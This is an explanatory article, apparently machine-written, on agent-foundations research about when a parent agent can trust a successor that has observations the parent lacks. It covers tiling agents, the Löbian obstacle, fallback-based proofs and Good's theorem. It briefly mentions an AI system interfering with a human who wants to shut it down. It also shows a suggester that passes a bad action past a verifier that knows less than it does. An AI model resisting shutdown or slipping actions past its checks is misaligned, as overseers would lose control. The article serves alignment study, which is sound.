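# Trusting a successor agent that acts on observations its creator never sees

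## What is the problem of trusting a successor that sees more than its creator?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a robot. Some agents can make other agents. An engineer writes a control program, a company appoints a manager for a distant branch, and a capable enough AI system might write its own replacement. The maker has to decide beforehand whether the new agent is worth having, without knowing what that agent will go on to learn. The branch manager, for example, will learn things about local customers that head office never hears. The problem of trusting a successor is to say when the maker can reasonably decide to create one, given only what the maker knows at the time.

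The *parent* is an agent that designs or approves a later agent, the *successor*. The successor has the same goal as the parent but will receive observations that the parent lacks.

### Building another agent and changing oneself

A program that edits its own source code faces much the same decision as one that builds a separate successor, so the word "parent" also covers a self-editing program before the edit. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a paper about machines that reason by formal proof, compares the two cases. A machine wants to know that a second machine reasons correctly before switching it on, and it wants to know the same about the rewritten version of itself before rewriting itself to become more intelligent. The project description *seeking collaborators* starts from the self-modifying case, in which the earlier and later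 agents are usually one agent at two times, and then widens the question to when one intelligence can trust another.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the fullest argument that there is "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same over time. The paper surveys the difficulties that face an agent which is part of the world it acts on. Someone playing a video game is outside the game, so he can look for the best sequence of button presses knowing that nothing in the game can alter him. A robot is part of its environment, and its actions can change its own circuits. The robot that will exist tomorrow is therefore one more thing in the environment that today's choices affect, as a successor would be.

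*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust between "agent-moments", where an agent-moment is an agent at the instant of a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another when it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. The two need not belong to the same continuing agent, so the definition applies to an AI system and its own later version, a human deciding whether to rely on an AI system, and an AI system deciding whether to interfere with a human who wants to shut it down.

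Demski and colleagues model self-modification as an action that forces certain responses into the agent's later behaviour. For example, a robot might resolder its own wiring and then react differently to some inputs. They assume that payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, so a response is worth the same to the parent whether the robot soldered it in or had it all along. This assumption would fail in an environment that punished a robot for having a program in one language rather than another, whatever the robot did. They exclude such environments as unfair, which seems reasonable, since no way of reasoning about successors could do well in an environment that penalized the reasoning itself.

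### The terms, and a coin

A small example will illustrate the remaining terms. Someone has tossed a fair coin, and the parent cannot see how it landed. The parent can act or leave things alone. Acting pays $50 if the coin landed heads and $10 if it landed tails. Leaving things alone pays $20 either way. The parent cares only about the money and values every dollar equally. It can choose now, or it can build a successor with a sensor pointed at the coin and let the successor choose.

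A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. The parent's credence in heads is 1/2. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by the credence that it will come about (utility is the measure of how much the agent values an outcome, which in this example is just dollars). For acting, that gives:

½ × $50 + ½ × $10 = $30

Leaving things alone gives $20, so a parent that has to choose blind will act.

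These figures describe the parent's beliefs. Demski and colleagues state that the probabilities in their formulas represent an agent's subjective beliefs, not objective facts. If the coin has two heads but the parent doesn't suspect it, $30 is still the right figure for the parent to use.

An *observation* is the information an agent has when it chooses. In the example, the successor's observation will be a reading of either "heads" or "tails". Demski and colleagues count memory as part of the observation, so an agent that remembers nine readings when it gets a tenth has a single observation containing all ten.

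A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. Two readings and two actions give four policies: always act, never act, act only on "heads", and act only on "tails". Always acting is worth $30 to the parent, and never acting is worth $20. If the sensor is accurate, acting only on "tails" is worse than both, because it yields $10 when the coin is tails and $20 when it is heads, for an average of $15. So a successor can see more than its parent and still earn only half of the $30 the parent would have earned without a sensor.

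*Conditionalization* is the standard rule for changing credences when evidence arrives. Demski and Garrabrant describe the idea behind it as starting with a large collection of possible environments and ruling out those that conflict with the facts observed. The credences in whatever survives then grow in proportion until they add up to 1 again. In symbols, the new credence in B after learning A is

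P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A)

The credence that a fair die shows a six is 1/6. Learning that the number is even, which had probability 1/2, raises that credence to 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. In the coin example, if the sensor never errs, a reading of "heads" raises the credence in heads from 1/2 to 1.

Last, a parent *endorses* a successor if it judges, by its own present beliefs and goals, that building the successor, or leaving it unaltered, is at least as good as the alternatives. This has the same form as the definition of trust that Demski and colleagues use, and two details of theirs carry over. First, a parent that is indifferent between leaving the successor alone and changing it still trusts it. Second, trust is relative to a particular list of possible changes, so a parent may trust its successor when the only alternative is to scrap it, but not when it could also give the successor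 a better sensor. In the coin example, the alternatives are acting blind for $30 and leaving things alone for $20, so the parent endorses the successor if it expects at least $30 from letting the successor choose.

Researchers say that a design *tiles* when it endorses successors built on the same design, so that the approval can repeat from one generation to the next, like tiles across a floor.

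### Why the parent cannot approve each response in advance

Trust looks easy in the coin case. The successor's full policy is to act if the sensor shows heads and do nothing if it shows tails, so the parent can write out both rules and check them. The parent could then build a device that only looks up the reading and carries out the matching rule.

Checking every line of the table quickly becomes impractical as the sensor delivers more data. Each extra bit of input doubles the number of lines, because every old case splits into one where the new bit is 0 and one where it is 1. A one-byte (eight-bit) reading needs 256 lines, and two such readings need 65,536. Ten readings, which hold only as much data as a ten-letter word, need 2^80 lines, or about 1.2 × 10^24. A parent that checked a billion lines a second would need about 38 million years to finish.

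Each line in the table could hold any of the available actions, so the number of possible tables is far larger than the number of lines. With two actions and a single byte of input, there are 2 to the power 256 possible policies, a number with 78 digits. Demski and Garrabrant raise this difficulty against the proposal that an agent should settle all of its reactions beforehand, from a state of ignorance, and then carry them out. The space of possible reactions to observations is much larger than the space of actions, and under the proposal the earlier, less capable agent has to search it.

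A successor's responses need not be written out as a table, because a short program can describe a long table. Real control systems work this way. The single line "open the valve if the pressure exceeds 5 bar" covers an unlimited number of readings. But a parent that approves this line has not inspected the individual responses, so it needs some other reason to think they are good.

Another reply is to leave the table blank and work out each line only when its reading turns up. This saves nearly all of the work, but the successor is the agent that has the reading, so it has to do the thinking, and the parent must again ask whether to trust it.

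Demski and colleagues run into the same issue mathematically. Assuming that only outward behaviour counts, they prove in a few lines that an agent which picks its whole policy in a single maximization will never strictly prefer to modify itself. They call the result "not very satisfying". If one computation fixes every response, there is no second decision point for the first to trust. It also isn't feasible to build a powerful agent like that, since a realistic agent has to do some new work when it meets a new situation.

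A parent that could fill in the whole table would not need a successor that thinks. It might still want the sensor, as the parent in the coin example does, and a simple mechanism alongside it to look up the answers. An intelligent successor is useful where the table has gaps, which is also where the parent cannot check the response in advance.

### The Vingean principle

The *Vingean principle*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is the requirement that a parent's trust in its successor not depend on predicting the successor's particular actions. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares give the reasoning in an abstract included in *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An agent that could predict its smarter successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as they are, so it has to reason about them abstractly. Fallenstein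 and Soares argue that a formal theory of self-improving agents should respect this limit.

The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* points out that its programmers decided to run it without knowing what moves it would make against Kasparov or how he would answer them. They could not picture how the game would end. They did know how the machine searched through possible continuations, and from that they reached a well-supported belief that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively about how to do so. This belief was about the kind of process that would produce the moves, so it did not require them to predict any single move.

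Yudkowsky also applies the idea to ordinary thinking. A chess player deciding whether to spend another minute on a position cannot know what it will think in that minute; if it knew, it would not need the minute. But it would not spend the minute if it expected those thoughts to aim at losing, so it is relying on a version of itself that is one minute older. Demski and Garrabrant give the everyday example of a driver who plans the route to an unfamiliar city but not every step of the journey, and relies on a later self to handle the rest.

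Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, a version of the same entry on a site for explanatory articles, summarizes the principle in one line: an agent must *usually* approve another's design without knowing its exact choices. The word "usually" is right, because the parent in the coin example can know its successor's whole policy.

Even so, that parent cannot say what the successor will do, because it does not know how the coin landed. Deep Blue's programmers had a similar gap in observation, since they did not know what Kasparov would play. They also had a gap in computation, since they could not work out which move the machine would choose in a given position, although the position and the program determined it in principle. The standard Bayesian theory of choice, which works with credences and expected utility, allows only for gaps in observation, because it assumes that agents see all the logical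 consequences of what they know. Demski and Garrabrant observe that, on this assumption, knowing that your later self will be rational amounts to knowing the exact policy it will follow. A parent of this idealized kind is uncertain about its successor's actions only because it is uncertain about the readings.

Fallenstein and Soares conclude that expected-utility maximization, as people commonly use it to model agents, fails to reflect the Vingean principle. To calculate what a successor is worth, the parent multiplies the probability of each possible reading by the expected payoff of whatever the successor would do on seeing it, then adds up the results. Doing this term by term requires knowing what the successor would do on every reading. Fallenstein and Soares turn instead to agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors, while granting that real agents are unlikely to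 base their behaviour entirely on proofs. The parent can also keep using probabilities if it finds an argument that covers every reading at once, as arguments about the value of better information do. Either way, the parent trusts a general fact about the successor, which it has to derive from its assumptions.

### What the parent takes for granted

One assumption is that the successor wants what the parent wants. Some theory supports this for an agent that modifies itself. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the agent still pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument and looked for situations in which it fails. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if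 and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself when it evaluates its options, and judges those consequences by its current goal. An agent that judged a future by whatever goal it would have by then could score higher by switching to a goal that is easier to satisfy.

The assumption has less behind it when the parent builds a separate agent from scratch. Demski and Garrabrant note that such a parent faces the problem of value loading, that is, of getting the intended goal into the new agent, more directly than one that only hands over to its future self. People, for a start, cannot write down exactly what they want. So treating construction and self-modification as one problem depends partly on stipulating that the goals match. With that stipulated, the open question is about knowledge, and the parent's case for endorsing the successor rests on three further assumptions:

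- *Sensor reliability*: the readings depend on the state of the world in the way that the parent's *sensor model* describes, the sensor model being the parent's beliefs about how likely each reading is in each state.
- *Proper updating*: the successor revises its credences by conditionalizing on everything it has learned, including the fact that it learned it.
- *Extension*: the successor keeps the parent's beliefs as its starting point and adds information to them, so that what it comes to know never contradicts what the parent knew.

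In the coin example, the parent would be assuming that the sensor shows "heads" when the coin is heads, that a successor that reads "heads" becomes confident of heads, and that the successor still agrees with the parent about the payoffs and about the coin having been fair. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the other two hold. For example, the successor could draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate sensor, or it could update correctly on the reading of a sensor wired backwards and become confident of the wrong result.

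## What must a parent prove about sensors when its successor reasons by logic?

The strictest way to justify trust in a successor is to prove that everything it does will be acceptable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, study agents that hold their successors to this standard. Each agent has a *theory*, which consists of axioms (sentences the agent accepts without argument) and rules for deriving further sentences from them. An action is *safe* if it will either achieve the goal or leave things at a harmless default, where nothing important happens. An agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action is safe, and does nothing if it finds no such proof.

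The parent can use this rule without predicting what its successor will do. It inspects the successor's design and confirms that the motors stay off until a proof checker has accepted a proof of safety. Then it argues about every action at once:

1. Suppose the successor takes some action.
2. Then the successor has proved that the action is safe.
3. So the action is safe.

The third line depends on trusting the successor's proofs. Suppose for now that the successor has the same axioms as the parent, and that the parent trusts everything that follows from them. This trust is hard to justify in formal logic, but even a parent that has it faces a problem when the successor uses a sensor.

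### A reading is a new premise

Suppose the goal in the earlier coin example is to receive at least $20. This goal is either met or missed, so $50 is no better than $20. Under the axioms that parent and successor share, acting pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails, and not acting pays $20 either way. The parent can prove from these axioms that not acting meets the goal. It can't prove that acting does, because the axioms don't specify how the coin landed.

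Now the successor reads "heads" and adds "the coin landed heads" to its premises. It proves that acting pays $50, which is at least $20, so it acts. The parent's argument doesn't cover this case, because the parent trusts whatever follows from the shared axioms, and the successor's conclusion also depends on a premise the parent never had. If the sensor had shown "tails", the successor would have added "the coin landed tails" instead, and the parent doesn't know which of the two premises is true.

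The successor doesn't need the sensor to meet this goal, since leaving things alone already guarantees $20. The sensor permits an action that the parent could never have justified without it, and the parent has to show that permitting this action does no harm.

### Putting the reading inside the proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff first try changing what the successor has to prove. It must now prove the conditional "if the reading is s and I do b, the result is safe" from the original axioms alone, without taking the reading as a premise. Logically, this is a small change, because whenever Q follows from some axioms together with P, "if P, then Q" follows from the axioms without P.

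In the coin example, the shared axioms must include a sensor model, such as "the sensor shows 'heads' only if the coin landed heads". The successor can then prove "if the sensor shows 'heads' and I act, I receive at least $20" using only premises the parent accepts.

The parent still doesn't know the reading, so it reasons about every possible one. For every reading s and every action b, the successor does b on seeing s only if the shared axioms prove that if the reading is s, then b is safe. When the successor acts, the reading will in fact be the s it saw, so its action will be safe. The parent can therefore trust the successor again without learning anything about the coin.

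A condition that covers "the reading" becomes harder to verify as sensors are added, because it has to cover every combination of their readings. Thirty yes-or-no sensors have more than a billion combinations, so verifying the condition one combination at a time is as impractical as checking a lookup table line by line.

The condition must also mention each sensor. This is awkward because Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want to allow for agents that build new sensors. If the successor adds a thermometer, the old condition doesn't include the temperature, and someone has to write and prove a longer one.

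People who build control systems usually reason from the individual sensors instead. An engineer who has tested thirty gauges and found each one accurate infers that whatever the controller concludes from them will be accurate too. She doesn't go through a billion combinations of readings before she trusts the controller.

### The central trust lemma

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other repair puts the engineer's argument into logic. The *central trust lemma* is the statement that whatever the successor believes is true of the world. (A lemma is a result that serves as a step towards another result.) Written out, the parent has to prove:

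If I build the successor, then for every sentence φ about the world, if the successor believes φ, φ is true.

To make "true of the world" exact, the parent uses a mathematical object that represents the whole environment, which the paper calls the *territory*. The territory includes the successor and its beliefs, so the parent has to distinguish those beliefs from what they describe. Similarly, a programmer who writes software for a delivery robot distinguishes a door from the entry in the robot's memory that stands for it. She wants to know that when the entry is marked "open", the door is open. The lemma generalizes this requirement to every sentence the robot might store.

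The parent can prove the lemma by induction, showing that the successor starts with only true beliefs and that no step it takes can add a false one. The successor's axioms must therefore be true. After that, it can gain beliefs only by deduction or from a sensor. Valid rules of deduction never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. For sensors, the parent must have established that they add a sentence only when the sentence is true.

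The successor acts only when it believes that the action is safe. Everything it believes is true, so the action is safe. The parent can prove this without mentioning any particular reading or action. Each new sensor requires one new check, that it adds only true sentences, so thirty sensors need thirty checks instead of a billion.

### One true reading and one false one

Suppose the coin landed heads and the sensor shows "heads". The successor builds up these beliefs:

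| | Belief | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the coin landed heads, acting pays $50 | Axiom |
| 2 | $50 is at least $20 | Axiom |
| 3 | The coin landed heads | Sensor |
| 4 | Acting pays $50 | Deduced from 1 and 3 |
| 5 | Acting pays at least $20 | Deduced from 2 and 4 |

All five beliefs are true. The successor acts and receives $50. If the coin had landed tails and the sensor had shown "tails", the successor could have proved only that acting pays $10. It would not have acted, and it would have received $20.

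Suppose the coin landed tails but the sensor shows "heads". The successor goes through the same five lines. The two axioms are still true and both deductions are still valid, so a proof checker would accept the proof. But line 3 is false, which makes lines 4 and 5 false too. The successor acts and receives $10, which misses the goal.

The parent's reasoning was valid in this case too. The parent proved that the successor's actions are safe *if* the sensors add only true sentences, but this sensor added a false one. A false reading can do more damage if it contradicts the axioms, because in standard logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, including "this action is safe".

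A thermometer that gives one wrong reading in a million doesn't meet this standard, so an honest parent can't prove the lemma for a successor that uses one. The parent has no way to say that the successor's beliefs are *nearly always* true and accept the small risk. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff later consider probabilities, but only in a rudimentary form.

The parent has to assume somewhere that the sensor is reliable, even if the sensor adds only a more modest sentence, such as "the display shows 'heads'". That sentence is true when the sensor is wrong about the coin, but the successor can't use it without another sentence connecting the display to the coin. If the connecting sentence is an axiom and the sensor is faulty, the axiom is false and the induction fails at its first step.

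The agents in these proofs add beliefs but never remove them, so a sensor must add only statements that stay true, such as "the coin landed heads". "The door is open" may become false, so a sensor that watches a door has to add something like "the door was open at noon". The successor then has to work out whether the door is likely to be open now.

### Löb's theorem

The lemma covers every sentence in the successor's language, so the parent needs a way to express the truth of all of them together. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that this can't be done within the same language without reproducing the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore give the parent ZF, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to support most of ordinary mathematics.

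This is enough for one parent and one successor. But an agent that builds the *parent* has to trust an agent that reasons in ZF, so it needs a theory that also assumes the ZF axioms have a model, meaning that some mathematical structure satisfies them all. The agent before that one needs an even stronger theory, and in general each parent has to assume more than the agent it builds.

Much the same thing happens without sensors, because of a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. *Löb's theorem* applies to any theory T that can express ordinary arithmetic and describe its own proofs. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. An agent using T can therefore prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ.

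The proof uses a sentence L which is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such self-referring sentences. Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". An agent using T can then argue as follows:

1. Suppose that T proves L. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so T also proves that it proves L.
2. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Putting this together with step 1, T proves φ.
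3. If T proves φ, then φ. So φ.

The agent has shown that if T proves L, then φ. This statement is L itself, so the agent has proved L. It follows that T proves L, which satisfies L's condition, and the agent can conclude φ, whatever φ is.

If φ is "0 = 1", then "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T doesn't prove 0 = 1, so it means that T is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that a theory which proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. No consistent theory of this kind can therefore prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

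If the parent and successor in the three-line argument both use T, the parent knows that the successor will have a T-proof that its action is safe. To conclude that the action *is* safe, the parent must also prove, for every action the successor might take, that if T proves the action is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove this only if it can already prove that all of those actions are safe, without relying on the successor's reasoning. But then there would be no point in making the successor look for proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the *Löbian obstacle*. The result is odd because the parent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even though the parent acts on its own proofs all the time.

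### Why the parent can't simply assume that it is right

One response is to give the agent an extra axiom saying that its successors' proofs are trustworthy. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, illustrate the consequences with the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and be in exactly the same position a moment later, running the same program.

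The agent reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Since it trusts its later self's proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, and it waits. The later self is in the same position and reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

The paradox suggests that the difficulty extends beyond formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the argument only needs an agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough, and that it also works against a system that Paul Christiano and others designed to avoid Löb's theorem by using probabilities. The obstacle even helps here, because an agent that reasons in standard set theory can't prove that waiting is acceptable and therefore presses the button. A way around the obstacle must let the parent approve good successors without letting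 it put off the task forever.

Several workarounds exist. The simplest is to start with a strong theory and step down to a weaker one with each rewrite. Theory 7 includes the axiom that whatever theory 6 proves is true, theory 6 includes the same axiom about theory 5, and so on, so an agent that starts with theory 7 can justify seven rewrites. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found a sequence of theories that never runs out, but its agents falsely believe that a standard set theory is contradictory. Benja Fallenstein improved on this with an endless sequence of theories that prove only true things, in which each theory trusts the next. That trust covers only statements that some checkable property holds at every time, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". Another method, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call *parametric polymorphism*, gives the theory a counter of unknown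 size that falls by one with each generation. They suggest, without proof, that this could also stop the sensor lemma from needing ever stronger theories. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar later worked on related problems in HOL, a logic used in computer proof checkers, in a 2015 paper. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers that paper.

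### Comparing the successor with a fallback

Fallenstein and Soares also prove a positive result about successors that make their own observations. Their agents judge actions by expected utility rather than by whether a goal is met. Each agent has a *fallback policy*, a default action for each observation, and departs from it only for an alternative with at least as much expected utility.

The agent has two parts. The *suggester* looks for a better action and may be as clever as the designer likes. It outputs an action and a proof that, given the current observation, the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The *verifier* checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action; otherwise it takes the fallback. Nobody has to trust the suggester, since a bad suggestion won't come with a valid proof.

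In the coin example, suppose the fallback is to leave things alone, which is worth $20. If the sensor is accurate and shows "heads", the suggester can prove that acting is worth $50, so the successor acts. If it shows "tails", acting is worth only $10, so no valid proof is available and the successor leaves things alone.

The parent also has this design, so before it builds the successor, it must prove that doing so is at least as good as its own fallback. Fallenstein and Soares show that it can do this if its theory proves three things.

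First, the parent needs a correct description of what building the successor leads to. Write EU for the parent's expected utility from building it. The description is:

EU = P(breakdown) × EU(breakdown) + the sum, over all readings o′, of P(o′) × EU(o′, the successor's action on o′)

A "breakdown" is a case where the successor no longer takes in a reading and chooses an action, perhaps because somebody has damaged its circuits. The parent's theory must define these quantities, but the parent doesn't need to calculate them.

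Second, the parent must prove that a successor that always used its own fallback would do at least as well as the parent's fallback. In other words, the sum above, with the successor's fallback in place of its real actions, must be at least the value of the parent's fallback.

Third, the parent has to prove that the successor's theory is *sound* on the relevant sentences, meaning that whatever the theory proves is true.

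Given these conditions, the parent can consider each possible reading separately, without ever finding out which one will turn up. On any reading, the successor either uses its fallback or has a proof that its action is at least as good as the fallback. Since the successor's theory is sound, the action really is at least as good. This holds for every reading, so averaged over readings, the successor does at least as well as its own fallback would, which is at least as well as the parent's fallback.

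Löb's theorem prevents the parent from proving soundness if the successor uses the same theory. Fallenstein and Soares point out that if the parent could, it could also prove the strange conclusion that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy there is. The Löbian obstacle therefore remains, but the result shows that unknown readings create no further logical difficulty once the parent has a successor whose theory it can trust and can describe the environment well enough.

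This result also asks less of the sensor than the central trust lemma does. Suppose the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, whichever way the coin landed, and that both agents know this. After a reading of "heads", the credence in heads is 0.9, and acting is worth

0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $10 = $46

This is still more than $20, so the successor can still prove what it needs to. It will sometimes act on a wrong reading and get $10, but this doesn't contradict the parent's proof, which was about the average. The proof does depend on the 10% figure being right. If the sensor is wired backwards, the parent's description of the environment is false, and its proof doesn't guarantee anything about what will happen.

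### Successors that the parent might fail to build

In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) adapts the proof to causal graphs, diagrams with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. The parent is a node whose input is its observation. The successor is a later node with its own observation, which the parent treats as a random variable with finitely many possible values. The parent builds the successor by taking an action that determines which program runs at the later node.

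Much as before, the parent must prove that the successor either uses its fallback or acts on a proof of improvement, that the successor's theory is sound, and that its fallback is good enough. The successor's code doesn't have to match the parent's, as long as the successor behaves this way. The parent must also prove that its own action will put the intended program at the intended node with probability 1.

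Soares calls that last condition very strong, since cosmic rays, unexpected faults or other agents could interfere with the programming. He shows that the parent can do without it if it can prove this instead:

P(failure) × EU(failure) + P(success) × EU(the successor's fallback) ≥ EU(the parent's fallback)

Suppose that building the successor fails 10% of the time and a failed machine earns nothing. If both fallbacks are to leave things alone, the left side is 0.1 × $0 + 0.9 × $20 = $18, which is less than $20, so the parent can't use the result to approve the successor. If the successor's fallback is to act, which is worth $30 on average, the left side is 0.9 × $30 = $27 and the parent can approve it.

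The $18 case also shows how conservative the condition is. Under it, the parent values a working successor as if it only ever used its fallback and ignores anything the successor might gain from its sensor, so the parent could reject a successor that was well worth building.

Soares describes one environment, Botworld, where a parent can prove what it needs to about its surroundings. Botworld is a simulated grid of squares containing robots, each of which runs on a programmable processor. A robot that knows the rules well enough can prove that it will succeed in programming certain nearby robots, or a new robot it can construct. Designers of a physical robot can't list the exact rules of its surroundings. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they think it is better suited to reasoning about a successor's source code, where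 an agent might want very high confidence in a particular property.

### The choice of fallback

Both 2014 results compare the successor with a fallback, but endorsing the successor requires comparing it with every alternative. In the coin example, a parent whose fallback is to leave things alone can prove that the successor is worth at least $20, but the parent could have made $30 by acting without observing the coin. To guarantee $30, both the parent and the successor would need a fallback of acting instead of leaving things alone. The suggester would then have to find a proof, on a reading of "tails", that leaving things alone is better.

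So the parent should choose the best fallback it can, but it must also be able to prove things about that fallback. The Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed, shows how this can go wrong. It rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on as it is, so its fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine can't prove its own theory consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could "prove" that any rewrite was better, and might by luck switch to the best possible policy. Because it can't rule this out, it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

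## When does a better-informed successor do better by its parent's lights?

The proofs in the last section rely on the fact that, in logic, new premises never invalidate an old proof. If an agent can deduce from its axioms that an action is safe, it can still deduce this after it adds premises, because every line of the old proof still follows. Logicians call this kind of reasoning *monotonic*. A successor with extra sensors can therefore prove everything it could have proved without them.

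Expected utility isn't monotonic, since new information can lower it. Acting on the coin is worth $30 before anyone looks, but only $10 after a reading of "tails". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) show that this is a problem for a parent that tries to extend the logical method to probabilities.

### A bad suggestion that passes the test

Suppose the parent stops requiring proofs of safety and uses a looser test, which allows the successor to take any action with an expected utility of at least $20. The successor again has a suggester and a verifier, and the parent has inspected only the verifier. Inspecting only the verifier was enough when the test required proofs, because the worst the suggester could do was fail to offer a good proof.

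Now suppose that the suggester has seen the coin, the verifier hasn't, and the suggester proposes acting only when the coin landed tails. The verifier uses its credence of 1/2 in heads to calculate an expected $30 from acting, so it approves the proposal, and the successor earns $10. When the coin lands heads, the suggester proposes nothing, so the successor doesn't act and earns $20. The successor therefore acts only on tails, which is the worst of the four policies.

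Every action the successor takes passes a $20 test, but the successor averages $15, which is less than the parent would get by acting blind or by doing nothing. The verifier calculates correctly for a coin that could have landed either way, but the successor acts only when the coin has landed tails. An insurer makes the same mistake if it prices policies for the average person but sells them only to the sick.

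### The stopgap and its defects

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff fix this by requiring the successor to observe every relevant uncertain variable before it acts. In the coin example, the verifier can't approve any action until it has observed the coin. It then approves acting if the coin landed heads, which makes acting worth $50, and rejects it if the coin landed tails, which makes acting worth $10. The suggester no longer knows anything relevant that the verifier doesn't, so the parent can trust the successor again without knowing how the coin landed.

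They offer this rule as a technical stopgap, and it has serious defects. Agents can rarely observe everything that matters. A farmer deciding whether to plant can't observe next month's rain, so under this rule he would never plant. An agent without a coin sensor could never act, even though acting without seeing the coin is worth $30. And once an agent has observed every variable, it has no uncertainty left to average over, so its expected utility is just its utility.

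The system also can't represent prior probabilities. Its agents never delete a belief, so if an agent recorded a prior probability of 0.7 as the value of a variable, and a sensor later set that variable to 1, the agent could deduce the contradiction 0.7 = 1. So the system leaves each variable blank until an observation fills it in. Ordinary probability theory doesn't have this problem, because the probability of heads and the probability of heads *given the reading* are separate quantities, and the first can stay at 0.7 when the second is 1.

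Another defect is that a wasteful plan can meet the threshold. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff imagine an agent that only needs an expected utility of 2 × 10^15 and finds an action that guarantees 10^16. It could take that action with probability 30%, do nothing with probability 60%, and destroy 10^16 units of value with probability 10%. This plan's expected utility is 0.3 × 10^16 − 0.1 × 10^16 = 2 × 10^15, which is exactly what the agent needs.

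Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also consider an agent that switches to any suggestion better than its current plan. Suppose such an agent is built to save humanity from an asteroid and starts with a plan to do nothing. Before it finds a way to save everyone, it might come across a plan to save a thousand people and then shut itself down, which it would accept because that is better than doing nothing. They leave open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should pursue its goals.

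### Using everything the successor knows

The verifier in the coin example went wrong because it left out something that another part of the successor knew. It broke the *principle of total evidence*, by which an agent should estimate the probability of a hypothesis by conditionalizing on all the relevant evidence available to it (Schurz 2024, *The Principle of Total Evidence*). According to Taroni, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed the principle in 1947.

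For the parent's purposes, the successor's total evidence is everything any of its components has learned that influences what the successor does, including the fact that the component learned it. The suggester's view of the coin influences what the successor does, so the verifier has to take it into account. The simplest way is to send the verifier the reading. Alternatively, a verifier that knows how the suggester works can treat the proposal as evidence. This suggester proposes acting only when the coin lands tails, so after a proposal the probability of heads is 0, acting is worth $10, and the verifier rejects the proposal.

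This requires much less than the stopgap does. The successor must use all its observations, but it can act before it has observed everything. For example, the farmer can plant based on a forecast.

Carl Hempel and Patrick Suppes argued that a coherent agent follows the principle automatically. If the agent is certain of some fact F, so that P(F) = 1, the rules of probability imply that P(H) = P(H | F) for any hypothesis H, so its credence in H already takes F into account. Schurz finds this insufficient, because real people estimate a probability by recalling a few relevant facts and can easily stop too soon. A successor made of several components can fail in a similar way, because the verifier's credences are coherent but don't take into account what the suggester saw.

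Coherence also doesn't explain why anyone should want to use more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes how the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised this problem in a 1957 paper. Ayer imagines betting on a horse named Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given that fact and many others about the race. Ayer was criticizing the view that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. On that view, both probabilities are correct. Anyone placing a bet would prefer to use the second, but the view doesn't explain why.

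### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer in a three-page note in 1967. He proved that an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by making a free observation before it chooses. He had in mind one person who observes and then decides, but the proof also applies to a parent and a successor if they have the same goal and the successor starts from the parent's beliefs.

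Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the idea with an analogy about taxes. A government has a list of possible tax regimes and wants to maximize total income. It can impose one regime on the whole country, or give each U.S. state whichever regime on the list is best for that state. Under the second plan, every state does at least as well as it would under any single national regime. Since everyone lives in exactly one state, the national total is at least as high too. A person can follow this argument without knowing which regime is best for any particular state.

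In the theorem, the readings take the place of Alabama and Alaska, and the parent's credences take the place of their populations. Let P stand for the parent's credences and u(a, s) for what action a pays when the world is in state s. The expected utility of a after a reading o is

E(a | o) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s | o) × u(a, s)

and E(a), without the reading, is the same sum with P(s) in place of P(s | o). Write "max over a" for the highest value that any available action gives. Good's theorem is that

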